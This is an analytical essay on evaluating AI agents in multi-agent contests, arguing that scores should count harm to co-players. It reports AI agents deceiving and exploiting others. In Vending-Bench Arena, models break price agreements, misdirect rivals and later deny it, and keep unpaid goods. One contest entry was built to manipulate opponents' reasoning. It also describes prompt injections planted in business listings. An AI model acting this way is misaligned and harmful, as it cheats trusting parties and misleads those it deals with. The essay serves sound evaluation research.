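The organisers expected individual performance and social welfare to go together. They write that agents "needed to cooperate skillfully" to do well as individuals, and that defection, though tempting in the short term, typically reduced both social welfare and the defector's own performance.

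The organisers scored agents by their cooperative strategies to avoid comparing the welfare of different people. That concern justifies not adding everyone's payoffs together, but it doesn't justify leaving out harm, because measuring H_j requires no such comparison.

### Does a high return show cooperation?

The organisers' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a cooperation-eliciting scenario, a focal agent does well if and only if it takes the available chances for mutual gain.
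2. The contest's scenarios were cooperation-eliciting.
3. Therefore, an agent that earned a high return in them took those chances, which is to say that it cooperated.

Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about harm needs a further premise:

4. An agent that takes the chances for mutual gain leaves its co-players no worse off than a decent reference agent would.

The first premise is a definition, so the argument depends on whether the scenarios fit it. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much that fit depends on the co-players. LibreTexts' *The Tournament* gives the payoffs used in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The contest's Reality Show substrate included a Prisoner's Dilemma, though not necessarily with these numbers.

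Suppose two players play ten rounds, and the co-player is one of two types. The first cooperates until the focal agent defects, then defects in every later round. The second always cooperates. The table shows the focal agent's total, rescaled by the theoretical limits of 0 and 50, and the co-player's loss compared with what it would have earned playing a reference agent that always cooperates.

| Focal agent | Co-player | Focal total | Rescaled | Co-player's total | Co-player's loss |
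|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Either type | 30 | 0.60 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | Defects for good once betrayed | 14 | 0.28 | 9 | 21 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 30 |
| Defects only in round 10 | Either type | 32 | 0.64 | 27 | 3 |

Against a co-player who stops cooperating once betrayed, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. That is less than half of what mutual cooperation earns, so a scenario with this co-player is roughly what the organisers had in mind. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 50, the highest possible score, and causes the co-player the greatest possible loss. A ranking by focal returns alone would therefore put the most harmful conduct in the table first.

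Mixing the two types helps only partly. If a share q of the co-players always cooperate and the rest retaliate against defection, a constant defector averages 14 + 36q, which exceeds a consistent cooperator's 30 once q is above four ninths. An agent that can use the conversation before play to tell the types apart cooperates with the retaliators and defects against the others. It averages 30 + 20q, which is more than a consistent cooperator earns whenever q is above zero.

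The last row is a problem even for the scenario with the less forgiving co-player. An agent that knows which round is the last can cooperate for nine rounds, then defect in the last and earn 32, because the co-player has no round left to retaliate. The agent has taken nearly every chance for mutual gain and has still harmed the co-player. The apple sale at 5.5 is another counterexample to the fourth premise, since both sides gain but the buyer does worse than with the reference seller.

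Resident mode gives the organisers a partial defence, because defectors then mostly meet copies of themselves. Suppose four copies of the focal agent and one unconditional cooperator each play ten rounds with each of the others. Copies that always defect average 20 per partner, since they get 10 from each other and 50 from the cooperator. Copies that always cooperate average 30. Resident mode therefore penalises indiscriminate defection, but an agent that recognises its copies, cooperates with them and defects only against the outsider averages 35.

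The organisers' background agents included naive altruists, which resemble the unconditional cooperator, and conditional cooperators, which resemble the player who retaliates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some groups in the final evaluation offered no opening for cooperation, so the second premise is false for those scenarios. A high return there may show that an agent defended itself well, but it can't show that the agent achieved mutual gains.

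The premise may well be true for the other scenarios, but the published results don't test it. A simple test would be to run every scenario with a constant defector in the focal seat, and then with an agent that cheats only trusting partners. If either earns more than a cooperative agent in a scenario, that scenario is not cooperation-eliciting. Neither agent appears in the published rankings, although at least one team did submit an agent built to manipulate others.

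A related contest also provides evidence against the inference. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied agents entered in the Melting Pot contest, the grid-world predecessor of the Concordia one, and found that some of the lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. That contest used different agents and games, so its results don't carry over directly, but its scenarios had much the same design.

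### What the rankings showed

The average entry scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.005. Averages varied widely between scenarios, exceeding half of the theoretical maximum in several and coming close to 90% of it in one. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for progress.

It is less clear what the scores measure progress towards. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always cooperate score 0.6 each, because only a player who defects against a cooperating partner in all ten rounds can score the maximum of 1. If the contest's theoretical maxima were also the highest payoffs that one player could obtain at others' expense, perfect cooperators would also have scored below 1, and an entry could have raised its score by exploiting others. In that case, a score of 0.426 doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of the available cooperation.

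The number of entries that beat the baseline depends on the test used. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 submissions beat its highest baseline, which matches the Elo table, where that baseline, rational_agent, ranks sixteenth of 26. Smith and colleagues applied a stricter test, using a statistical model that allows for some scenarios being harder than others and estimates how uncertain each difference in performance is. By that test, only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, and most of the rest did about as well or significantly worse.

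In the final, the leading five played alongside each other and the baseline, and the order changed:

| Entry | First-phase Elo (rank of 26) | Final Elo (rank of 6) | Final rank by all three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) | 5 |
| Taehun Cha's agent | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) | 1 |
| Hyeonggeun Yun's loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) | 3 |
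| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) | 6 |

MegaMind fell from first by Elo in the first phase to last in the final, below the baseline it should have beaten about two times in three. The voting methods put it fourth in the final but give the same top three as Elo, so Cha's victory there looks solid. His first-phase rank depended much more on the method: he was second by Copeland's method, fourth by Elo, eighth by Ranked Pairs and thirteenth by an experimental method that treats every run as a separate election. The same three agents came out strongest under every method only in the final, though Smith and colleagues write this without that qualification.

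Chance may explain MegaMind's fall, because the five best entries in the first phase were within 26 Elo points of each other, and an entry with a 26-point lead should win only 54 comparisons in 100. Another possible explanation is that MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and this worked better on the organisers' background agents than on rival entries. If so, it may have been good at finding mutual gains with conditional cooperators, or at taking advantage of trusting ones. The background agents' payoffs would distinguish these two possibilities, but the rankings don't include them.

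In the survey after the contest, some participants complained that metrics such as Elo sometimes did not match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

### What "discouraging antisocial behavior" measures

While designing the scenarios, the organisers tagged them with the abilities they thought an agent would need. They finished before the competition began, so the submissions could not influence the tags. The eight tags were negotiation, persuasion, coordination, calculation, hidden information, social networks, convention following and discouraging antisocial behavior. Results for the last tag, which applied to Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, seem at first to concern harmful conduct.

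Smith and colleagues apply that tag to scenarios where agents must recognise other players' uncooperative actions and "appropriately sanction" them to keep cooperation going. An agent that never cheats anyone still lacks this ability if it lets others cheat with impunity, so a low result doesn't necessarily mean that an agent behaved antisocially. An agent that punishes cheats severely does have the ability, and since a sanction usually makes its target worse off, a high result may even go along with more harm to co-players, though perhaps harm that they deserved.

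The measurement is also indirect. The organisers estimated that five of the tags, including this one, each lowered an average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. They then used a statistical model to infer each agent's abilities from its scores and the scenarios' tags. By this method, the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, and the top agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion.

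This calculation estimates an agent's ability to sanction others from how much it earned in the tagged scenarios, without checking whether it sanctioned anybody. A worker who stays at his job while four colleagues strike earns 5 instead of 3, so free-riding could raise his estimated ability to discourage free-riding. Similarly, an agent that persuades people with lies gets the same credit for persuasion as one that uses good reasons, if both earn the same amount.

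Some tags are also hard to separate from the games they label. In the published list, convention following applies only to Reality Show, and coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to Pub Coordination. A poor result on one of these tags may reflect weakness in the named ability or anything else that makes that game hard. For the ability profiles, the organisers kept only the tags that went with lower scores, so every tag in the profiles necessarily marks a difficulty.

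The definition of the negotiation tag fits badly with the contest's premise. The tag covers scenarios where agents must achieve "the best outcome possible for themselves" by communicating with others. In Haggling, that could mean either a deal that suits both merchants or the highest price the buyer can be talked into paying.

### The missing harm figures

Smith and colleagues publish no background returns, either overall or for individual entries, substrates or modes, so readers can't calculate what a co-player lost by meeting one entry instead of another. They also don't report how often a co-player ended up worse off than with no deal, or how the worst-treated co-player in a group fared. They don't separate the naive altruists from the conditional cooperators, the comparison that would reveal exploitation. They had a language model rate the transcripts for traits such as fairness and aggressiveness,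 but did not use those ratings in the ranking.

The Melting Pot contest's organisers had already compared focal and background returns. Concordia had metrics for goal achievement and morality by May 2024, according to the *Changelog*, but the contest paper contains no results from a morality metric.

Researchers could calculate most of the missing figures without running a new contest. The organisers had already run rational_agent on the held-out scenarios, and it could serve as the reference agent. If the stored logs contain the co-players' scores, researchers can calculate H_j for each entry by subtraction. Otherwise, anyone with access to the same small model can rerun the episodes, because the scenarios and submitted agents are public. The choice of reference agent would still need justification, since a "rational" agent may itself bargain hard.

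Researchers could in principle also run the same code on a stronger model, because the teams submitted only scaffolding. The focal returns would be hard to interpret without the background returns, however. A stronger model may be better at finding deals that suit everyone or at noticing which partners never retaliate, and either ability would raise its score.

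## Exploitation of trusting or weak co-players

An agent that can tell which partners never retaliate may stop guarding against them, which saves both sides from having to check on each other. It may also cheat the partners who will tolerate it. This cheating is exploitation, which has three conditions: the focal agent gains, the co-player loses against a stated baseline, and the gain depends on the co-player's weakness or trust. To check the last condition, an evaluator has to vary how trusting the co-player is.

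### Replacing a wary co-player with a trusting one

Suppose the evaluator writes two versions of the same buyer. They have the same money, goods and life history, but the wary one checks what she hears and the trusting one believes it. The evaluator runs the tested agent many times with each version and reports two changes:

ΔF = E[u_i | π, T] − E[u_i | π, W]

ΔC = E[u_j | π, T] − E[u_j | π, W]

Here u_i is the focal agent's payoff, u_j is the co-player's payoff, π is the tested agent, and T and W denote the scenario with the trusting and wary versions of the co-player. A positive ΔF with a negative ΔC means that the agent earned more, and the co-player less, when the co-player was trusting than when it was wary.

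In the invented apple sale, the apples cost the seller 2 and are worth 6 to the buyer. The wary buyer looks up the resale price, while the trusting buyer takes the seller's word for it. Each pair of payoffs lists the seller's payoff first.

| Seller's policy | With the wary buyer | With the trusting buyer | ΔF | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Charges everyone 5.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
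| Charges the wary 4 and the trusting 7 | 2, 2 | 5, −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Charges everyone 7 | 0, 0 (no sale) | 5, −1 | +5 | −1 |

The seller who charges 5.5 is hard on both buyers, but his profit doesn't depend on either of them being gullible. The seller who always charges 7 never tries to tell buyers apart, yet he makes all his money from the trusting ones because the wary ones don't buy.

The report has to include both changes because trust often helps the person who gives it. If an honest seller charges 4, the trusting buyer is left with 2, while the wary buyer, who spends 1 on having the apples inspected, is left with 1. If the inspection also costs the seller something, he too does better with the trusting buyer. ΔF is then positive, as it is for the cheats, and only the sign of ΔC distinguishes him from them.

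A trusting co-player might also do badly with everybody. Perhaps she miscounts her change, and would lose a coin to the most scrupulous merchant in Fruitville. The evaluator can allow for this by running the reference agent with both versions as well and calculating

H_j(T) − H_j(W)

which is the harm the tested agent does to the trusting version minus the harm it does to the wary one. A loss that the buyer would suffer with any seller cancels out. The same subtraction works for the focal agent's gain.

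H_j(T) itself must also be positive. Suppose the reference seller charges 5, and the tested seller charges wary buyers 3 and trusting buyers 4.5. A trusting buyer pays more than a wary one, but less than the reference seller would have charged her. She can complain of unequal treatment, but she has suffered no harm relative to this baseline.

The naive altruists and conditional cooperators among the contest's background agents were already rough versions of the two co-players. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, replacing a player who retaliates with one who never does gives a constant defector a ΔF of +36 and a ΔC of −9. However, these two types differ in how they respond to betrayal, not in what they believe. Before testing trust in a seller's claims, the evaluator would want to tell both versions the same obvious falsehood and confirm that only one believes it.

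### What the contest told its entrants

Smith and colleagues write that the test scenarios contained "multiple opportunities for exploitation of irrational behavior", but they do not specify whose irrational behaviour they mean. The phrase that follows mentions vulnerability to exploitation by others, which suggests the focal agent's own mistakes. However, the focal agent could also exploit a background agent that behaves irrationally, and the naive altruists were presumably included for their naivety.

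Entrants received a clearer instruction, which was to design agents that could find and carry out cooperative strategies "while minimizing irrational losses". These losses are the focal agent's own. If the agent believes a false claim and pays 7 for apples worth 6, it incurs such a loss and its score falls. If it is instead the seller and talks a background buyer into paying 7, it incurs no loss and its score rises.

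The first half of the instruction can fairly be read as the organisers' attempt to rule out swindling a buyer, which is hardly a cooperative strategy. But the ranking penalised swindling only if the scenario made it unprofitable, and a co-player who never retaliates gives a swindler no reason to stop.

An agent can guard against losses without exploiting anyone. The team behind the Soft Negotiator entry describes an agent that minimises its worst-case losses while maximising the gains of others. A similar instruction would have asked an agent to protect both itself and its co-players.

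### What the teams set out to do

At least one team took the opposite course. In the team accounts published by Smith and colleagues, it described the strategy of its agent, peace_agent, as "adversarial" and focused on "manipulating opponent reasoning". The agent selectively repeated what its opponents had said they would do, with changes. The team hoped to exploit the limits of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up facts and patterns from the text in its prompt.

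An invented exchange shows how this could work in Concordia. Linnea says she might pay one and a quarter coins if the apples are sound. The manipulator thanks her for agreeing to one and a quarter. Her agent stores that sentence in its memory, and a few turns later it appears in the prompt the model uses to choose her next action. A small model with a long transcript may well continue as though she had agreed, without checking what she actually said.

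The team also described the contest as a zero-sum competitive environment, where one side's gain is another's loss, although most of the scenarios were not zero-sum. Places in a ranking are, and a team looking at the leaderboard could easily come to see the games the same way. In the first phase, that view made little sense even as a way to win, because cheating the organisers' background agents took nothing from a rival team.

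The description is good evidence of what the team intended, but without a rank, a return or a co-player's payoff, nobody can tell whether peace_agent manipulated anyone successfully. No agent called peace_agent appears in the published ranking. The team may have submitted it under a different name, since three other agents that teams described, own_agent, gz475 and Soft Negotiator, are also missing under those names.

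Other descriptions are more ambiguous. The team behind suCCess wrote that its design improved the agent's perception of others' "tendencies and vulnerabilities", and that this helped both cooperation and performance. An agent that knows a fellow worker is afraid of losing a week's pay could use this to reassure him or to frighten him out of the strike. The entry ranked 22nd of 26 by Elo, so any insight it had into others did not bring it high returns.

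The same goes for Sherlock and Secret AIgent, the entries that tried to recognise copies of themselves. Neither team said it planned to treat strangers badly. But an agent that reserves its cooperative strategy for its copies must use a different one with background agents, and the descriptions don't show how generous that other strategy was. Secret AIgent's team also gave its agent game-theoretic advice and personality traits selected through an evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best.

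Secret AIgent came 20th by Elo with a rating of 1460, and Sherlock came 23rd with 1441. These ratings imply that Secret AIgent should earn more than the organisers' baseline in about 48 comparisons out of 100, and Sherlock in about 45, so recognising copies gave neither a visible advantage. The detection may have failed, or it may have worked while other parts of the design performed poorly.

An evaluator could adapt the swap to test how such copies treat outsiders. In resident mode, the evaluator would replace one copy of the focal agent with a stranger that behaves the same way but lacks whatever sign the copies use to recognize each other. If the stranger earns less than the copy did, the group is discriminating against outsiders. If the remaining copies also earn more than they did before the replacement, they are profiting from that discrimination.

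### Counting what a manipulator earns

Later tests record more of what happens to the other party in a bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulated market, built by a team at Microsoft, in which language-model agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for one. The experiments used invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, in markets of either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

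Unlike the contest report, the paper gives its payoff formula:

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having her request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity she asked for and 0 otherwise. The experimenters set V at twice the average price of the items. If tacos and a drink cost $10 on average, V is $20, and a customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating she wanted gains $10. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses $10. This makes it easy to see how much a customer loses when her agent is too trusting.

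Bansal and colleagues tested the customers' agents by writing manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions and comparing the results with those from honest descriptions. Some was conventional puffery and fraud, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The rest was prompt injection, text that imitates an instruction to the model. The basic version told customers' agents always to choose a certain restaurant. The strong version announced an emergency and claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating the restaurant's competitors.

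The measure was the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that the manipulative business received. With GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as customers, the average mostly stayed below one. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tricks, while Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strong prompt injection in the restaurant market, where the average was 1.6. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator, and fake credentials and popularity claims also misled the two open models.

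This is close to half of the swap. The manipulative text stays the same, a gullible model replaces a wary one, and the manipulator's income rises. The experiment doesn't include the other half, the change in the customer's payoff, because payments to a business are not the same as losses to a customer. If the restaurant with the fake award serves the right food at a fair price, its customer loses nothing, and the harm falls on the honest restaurant competing with it. The same runs could presumably provide the customers' utilities, since the software calculates them.

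The experiment also tests the potential victims rather than the exploiters. The researchers wrote the manipulations themselves, so the results don't show how often a business's agent would invent an award on its own.

A low figure can also mislead, because it may reflect incompetence rather than wariness. Qwen3-14B paid very little to all co-players, including manipulators. It often stopped before completing a payment, and sometimes described its own action as wrong while carrying it out. It would therefore be a poor choice for the wary co-player in an evaluation.

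A model that resists manipulation can still be exploited in other ways. Every model in the study favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases, while third proposals rarely succeeded. Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this habit without lying, by answering fast and charging more. To test for this, an evaluator would compare a customer who accepts the first offer with one who waits for three.

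Customers' agents also lost money when nobody was exploiting them. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare, the sum of all customers' utilities, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra options led agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. A business that sells to such a customer gains from her agent's weakness, even though it may only have answered a message.

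### Rivals in the vending business

The best evidence of what agents do to each other unprompted comes from a competition that Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has run with successive commercial models. *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player test, has a model manage a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, and scores it by the money in the bank at the end. In the competition, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the July 2026 round, the models knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could complain to a management that never intervened, according to Inc. Russia.

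Nobody tells the models to cheat in this test. Andon Labs identifies exploitation from the agents' messages and reasoning. The earliest well-known example dates from February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was competing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, and Opus sold it supplies at markups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., listed "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation" among the worrying behaviours. Futurism adds that Opus deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in simulated time.

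A pricing agreement in the July 2026 round is a cleaner example of gaining from trust. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Inc. Russia reports, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent, and its competitor Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also describes Sol proposing the minimum and then undercutting it. A competitor that doubted the promise and checked prices every hour would have lost very little. Opus limited its loss by matching the new price within a day, and Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

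The people buying the water had no say in the agreement. When it held, they paid the floor price or more, so the competitors cooperated at the buyers' expense. The buyers' only protection in this case was that one of the competitors cheated. An evaluation therefore has to weigh a co-player's gain from cooperating with the focal agent against the effects on third parties.

In that round Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Opus broke the most agreements but finished slightly behind Sol. Kimi broke the fewest and finished with less than half as much as either competitor, but that may be because it was worse at running a shop rather than because the others exploited it.

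Publishing everyone's balance improves on the contest, which published only focal returns, but it still doesn't supply a baseline. One candidate is each model's result when playing alone, which the single-player leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) report.

| Agent | Arena round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
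| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $9,619 | about $7,400 | about −$2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | about −$4,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | $10,530 | −$3,898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −$1,141 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −$2,607 |

All five earned less with competitors nearby, including the winners of both rounds. One would expect this when three machines share a street, and it would be odd to call it harm. Replacing one of the three agents with a reference agent would account for ordinary competition, because the reference agent would also take customers. To measure what Opus 5 did to Kimi K3, Andon Labs would have to rerun the July round with a more scrupulous agent in Opus's place. Instead, each round from June to September used an entirely new set of agents.

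The reports also show why a plan to exploit should not count as exploitation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. But Fable came last in that round, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in its five Arena runs. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten.

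Conduct varies considerably between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and lower earnings than with earlier models. In the four games of September 2026, none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the games, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A supplier who sends a second crate by mistake and asks no questions is a clear example of a trusting co-player. Andon Labs reports the competing agents' balances, but the score doesn't count suppliers' losses.

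The models knew that all this took place in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs accepts that its findings are closer to individual observations than to a basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that people can normally tell a game from real life, whereas no one has yet shown that current models can. His argument is a reason to take the incidents seriously, but it isn't evidence of how often they would happen in a real business.

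### Hard bargaining

Many people will see some of this as ordinary bargaining, because an agent acts for someone who wants a good price. Bansal and colleagues instructed their customers' agents to find the cheapest offer that met every requirement, as most users would. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that some of the benchmark's suppliers are adversarial. An agent that trusts their first quotes will soon run out of money. If evaluators counted every good deal as exploitation, they would favour agents that give away their users' money.

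The objection is right that price alone does not show exploitation. A tough bargain between two parties who both know what the goods are worth and can both walk away is not exploitation under the three conditions, because neither party's gain depends on the other's weakness. Whether a particular deal fits that description depends on the baseline and on what the co-player could understand and refuse. Readers can't tell hard bargaining from exploitation unless the evaluator states both.

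Whether the sale to the rival with empty shelves harmed the rival depends on the baseline. Suppose a chocolate bar costs $1 wholesale and sells for $2.50 from the machine, and Opus charges its rival $1.75. The rival makes 75 cents on each bar. It would have made nothing with an empty machine, so it gained relative to the no-interaction baseline. If the baseline is instead a reference agent that passes on spare stock at cost, the rival would have made $1.50 on each bar, so it lost 75 cents. Few people think competitors are obliged to sell to each other at cost, so someone who calls this sale exploitation needs to defend that baseline or propose another.

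The rival was also weak because it was in need, not because it was ignorant. It could see the price and work out that the purchase would still be profitable. An evaluator can test the effect of need by replacing a rival that has full shelves with one that has empty shelves. The result should be reported separately from that of the swap for trust, because people disagree much more about charging the needy extra than about cheating the credulous. Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier is different because the competitor loses by believing the advice, and a warier one that asked for a second quote would not. That loss is unacceptable under any plausible standard of fair trade.

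To report a co-player's competence, the evaluator has to measure it. Before the main test, the evaluator can let each co-player deal with an honest seller at a fixed price, then make it a series of clearly losing offers and count how many it accepts. A buyer who accepts half of them will make almost any seller look like an exploiter, while one who accepts none gives even a determined cheat no chance to exploit it, so the cheat will look fair. The contest used a single model, so focal agents probably had little advantage over their co-players in understanding. An agent that deals fairly with its equals may behave differently with a much weaker model or a tired person, so the test needs co-players at several levels of competence.

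## Deception of co-players: false statements, broken promises and changed beliefs

An agent that exploits a co-player's trust usually does it by talking. To sell apples worth 6 for 7, for example, a seller has to give the buyer a false idea of their value. A text simulation records everything the seller says, but the transcript alone rarely shows whether the seller deceived the buyer, because the same sentence can be a lie, an honest mistake or the truth, depending on facts outside the conversation. Evaluators therefore have to decide before the run which of those facts to record.

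### What the log must contain

Suppose Maeve is selling Linnea a crate of week-old apples. Another merchant asked about them yesterday but didn't buy them. Maeve can mislead Linnea or let her down in several ways, and proving each requires different evidence.

| Type | Example | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Maeve says the apples are fresh | The statement and the apples' true age |
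| Lie | Maeve says so although she knows their age | The statement, the true age and Maeve's private information when she spoke |
| Misleading truth | Maeve mentions the merchant who asked, but not that he walked away | The statement, the full facts, Maeve's private information, and Linnea's belief before and after |
| Broken promise | Maeve promises to hold the crate until evening and sells it at noon | The promise, the later action and anything that changed in between |
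| Successful deception | Linnea comes to believe that the apples are fresh because of what Maeve said or left out | The truth, what Maeve said, and Linnea's belief before and after |

In Concordia, Maeve's observations show whether she ever learned how old the apples were, and her agent's prompt shows whether the language model was given that fact when it wrote "fresh". An evaluator who wants to call the statement a lie should therefore save the full prompt for every utterance.

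Broken promises raise a similar problem. Maeve may have meant to keep the crate and changed her mind when a better offer came along, or she may have planned to sell it from the start. Only a record of her plan from before she made the promise can show which is true.

Whether a deception succeeds depends on the listener, and cannot be judged only from whether the speaker's statement was true. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, give two examples from house sales. In one, a seller truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer, who cares about bedrooms, wrongly infers that it has many of those too. In the other, a seller falsely calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly concludes that it has the bedrooms she needs.

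Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Abdulhai and colleagues recount that some reject the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", because it covers honest mistakes. Others think a person can deceive without knowing that the belief they cause is false, or by letting someone remain mistaken. The last row of the table uses the broader view, which does not require intention.

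### Checking the contest's transcripts

Smith and colleagues list promise-keeping first among the social abilities that the contest's scenarios test, but they report no deception rate or count of broken promises. Researchers with access to the logs could calculate some of these figures, more easily for some substrates than for others.

Broken promises are easiest to measure in Reality Show, because an evaluator can compare each promise from the talking phase with the choice that followed it. The evaluator should report broken promises as a share of promises made. Dividing by the number of rounds instead would make a contestant who never promises anything look honest.

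Most of the work in measuring broken promises is deciding what counts as a promise. "I'll cooperate" is a promise, but "we'd both do better if we cooperated" is only an argument, and whether "I'll cooperate if you do" counts depends on what the other contestant replies. Two people should independently code a sample of conversations to measure how often they disagree.

Results for the three games in Reality Show also need separate columns, because breaking a promise has different effects in each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contestant who promises to cooperate and then defects gains by making the partner worse off. In Stag Hunt, a contestant who promises to join the hunt but stays away denies both players their best outcome if the partner turns up, so a broken promise there suggests fear or confusion more than greed.

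In State Formation, an evaluator could compare the help a village promises with the help it sends. In Pub Coordination, players mostly deceive by silence, so the evaluator would need to confirm from the log that a player who kept quiet about a closed pub had observed the closure. The team that entered peace_agent planned for it to repeat opponents' statements with changes. An evaluator could easily check for this because the original statement is in the same transcript.

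Lies are harder to identify in haggling. In the excerpt that Smith and colleagues publish, Maeve tells Linnea, "I paid two coins a piece for them," and offers the apples for one and a half. This is a lie only if the simulation recorded a different cost and Maeve's agent had access to it. Smith and colleagues don't give her recorded cost, so readers can't tell. She may have paid two coins and be selling at a loss, as a merchant with bruised fruit might, or she may have paid one and made up a figure that makes her price look generous.

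The simulation may also never have fixed what Maeve paid. In that case, the model added a detail to the story, as language models often do, and there is no fact to compare it with. Even proof that Maeve lied would not show that Linnea believed her. To show that, the evaluator would need Linnea's estimate of Maeve's costs before and after the sentence. To find out whether the lie cost Linnea anything, the evaluator would also need the price she would have paid without it.

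### When a broken promise is incoherence

A 9-billion-parameter model like the one used in the contest can promise one thing and do another without any plan to deceive. In the survey after the contest, entrants named frequent mismatches between what their agents said and what they then did among their hardest problems. The teams were trying to remove these mismatches, so at least some of the broken promises in the logs were probably unintended faults.

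Concordia's design makes such faults likely, because a promise from several turns ago influences a choice only if the agent's code includes it in the new prompt. Entrants also complained of text-length restrictions and incomplete logs. A length limit can cut a promise from the agent's prompt, and a gap in the log can hide from the evaluator the message in which the partner released the agent from that promise.

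A control can separate incoherence from deception. The evaluator repeats the test with the same characters and talking phase, but changes the payoffs so that the agent no longer gains anything by breaking its promise. Ideally, keeping the promise should have a slightly higher payoff, because an agent that gets the same payoff either way may choose at random, which looks like incoherence.

Suppose an agent breaks 30% of its promises under the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and 22% in the control. The payoffs then account for only eight percentage points, and most of the broken promises have nothing to do with the temptation to cheat. With 200 promises in each condition, even the eight-point gap is doubtful, because a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in fifteen if the true rates were equal.

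Two further checks are easy to run. Just before the decision, the evaluator can ask a copy of the agent what it promised. If the copy can't say, the promise is no longer in the agent's memory. The evaluator can also count how often an agent announces that it will defect and then cooperates. A confused agent will make this mistake as well as the reverse, whereas an agent that breaks its word for gain will mostly promise to cooperate and then defect.

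A promise that an agent breaks through incoherence harms its partner as much as one it breaks deliberately, so it should count as a harm even when it doesn't count as a deception.

### Measuring what the listener believes

Marwa Abdulhai, who also co-authored the contest report, and her colleagues built their measure of deception around the listener. In each of their simulated conversations, one language model plays a speaker who knows a set of facts. Another plays a naive listener, whose prompt gives no hint that the speaker might deceive. A separate model reads the conversation so far, along with the listener's private information, and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. "Belief misalignment" is the change in the listener's error, divided by the number of things the speaker said:

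R = (1/n) · ( ‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖ )

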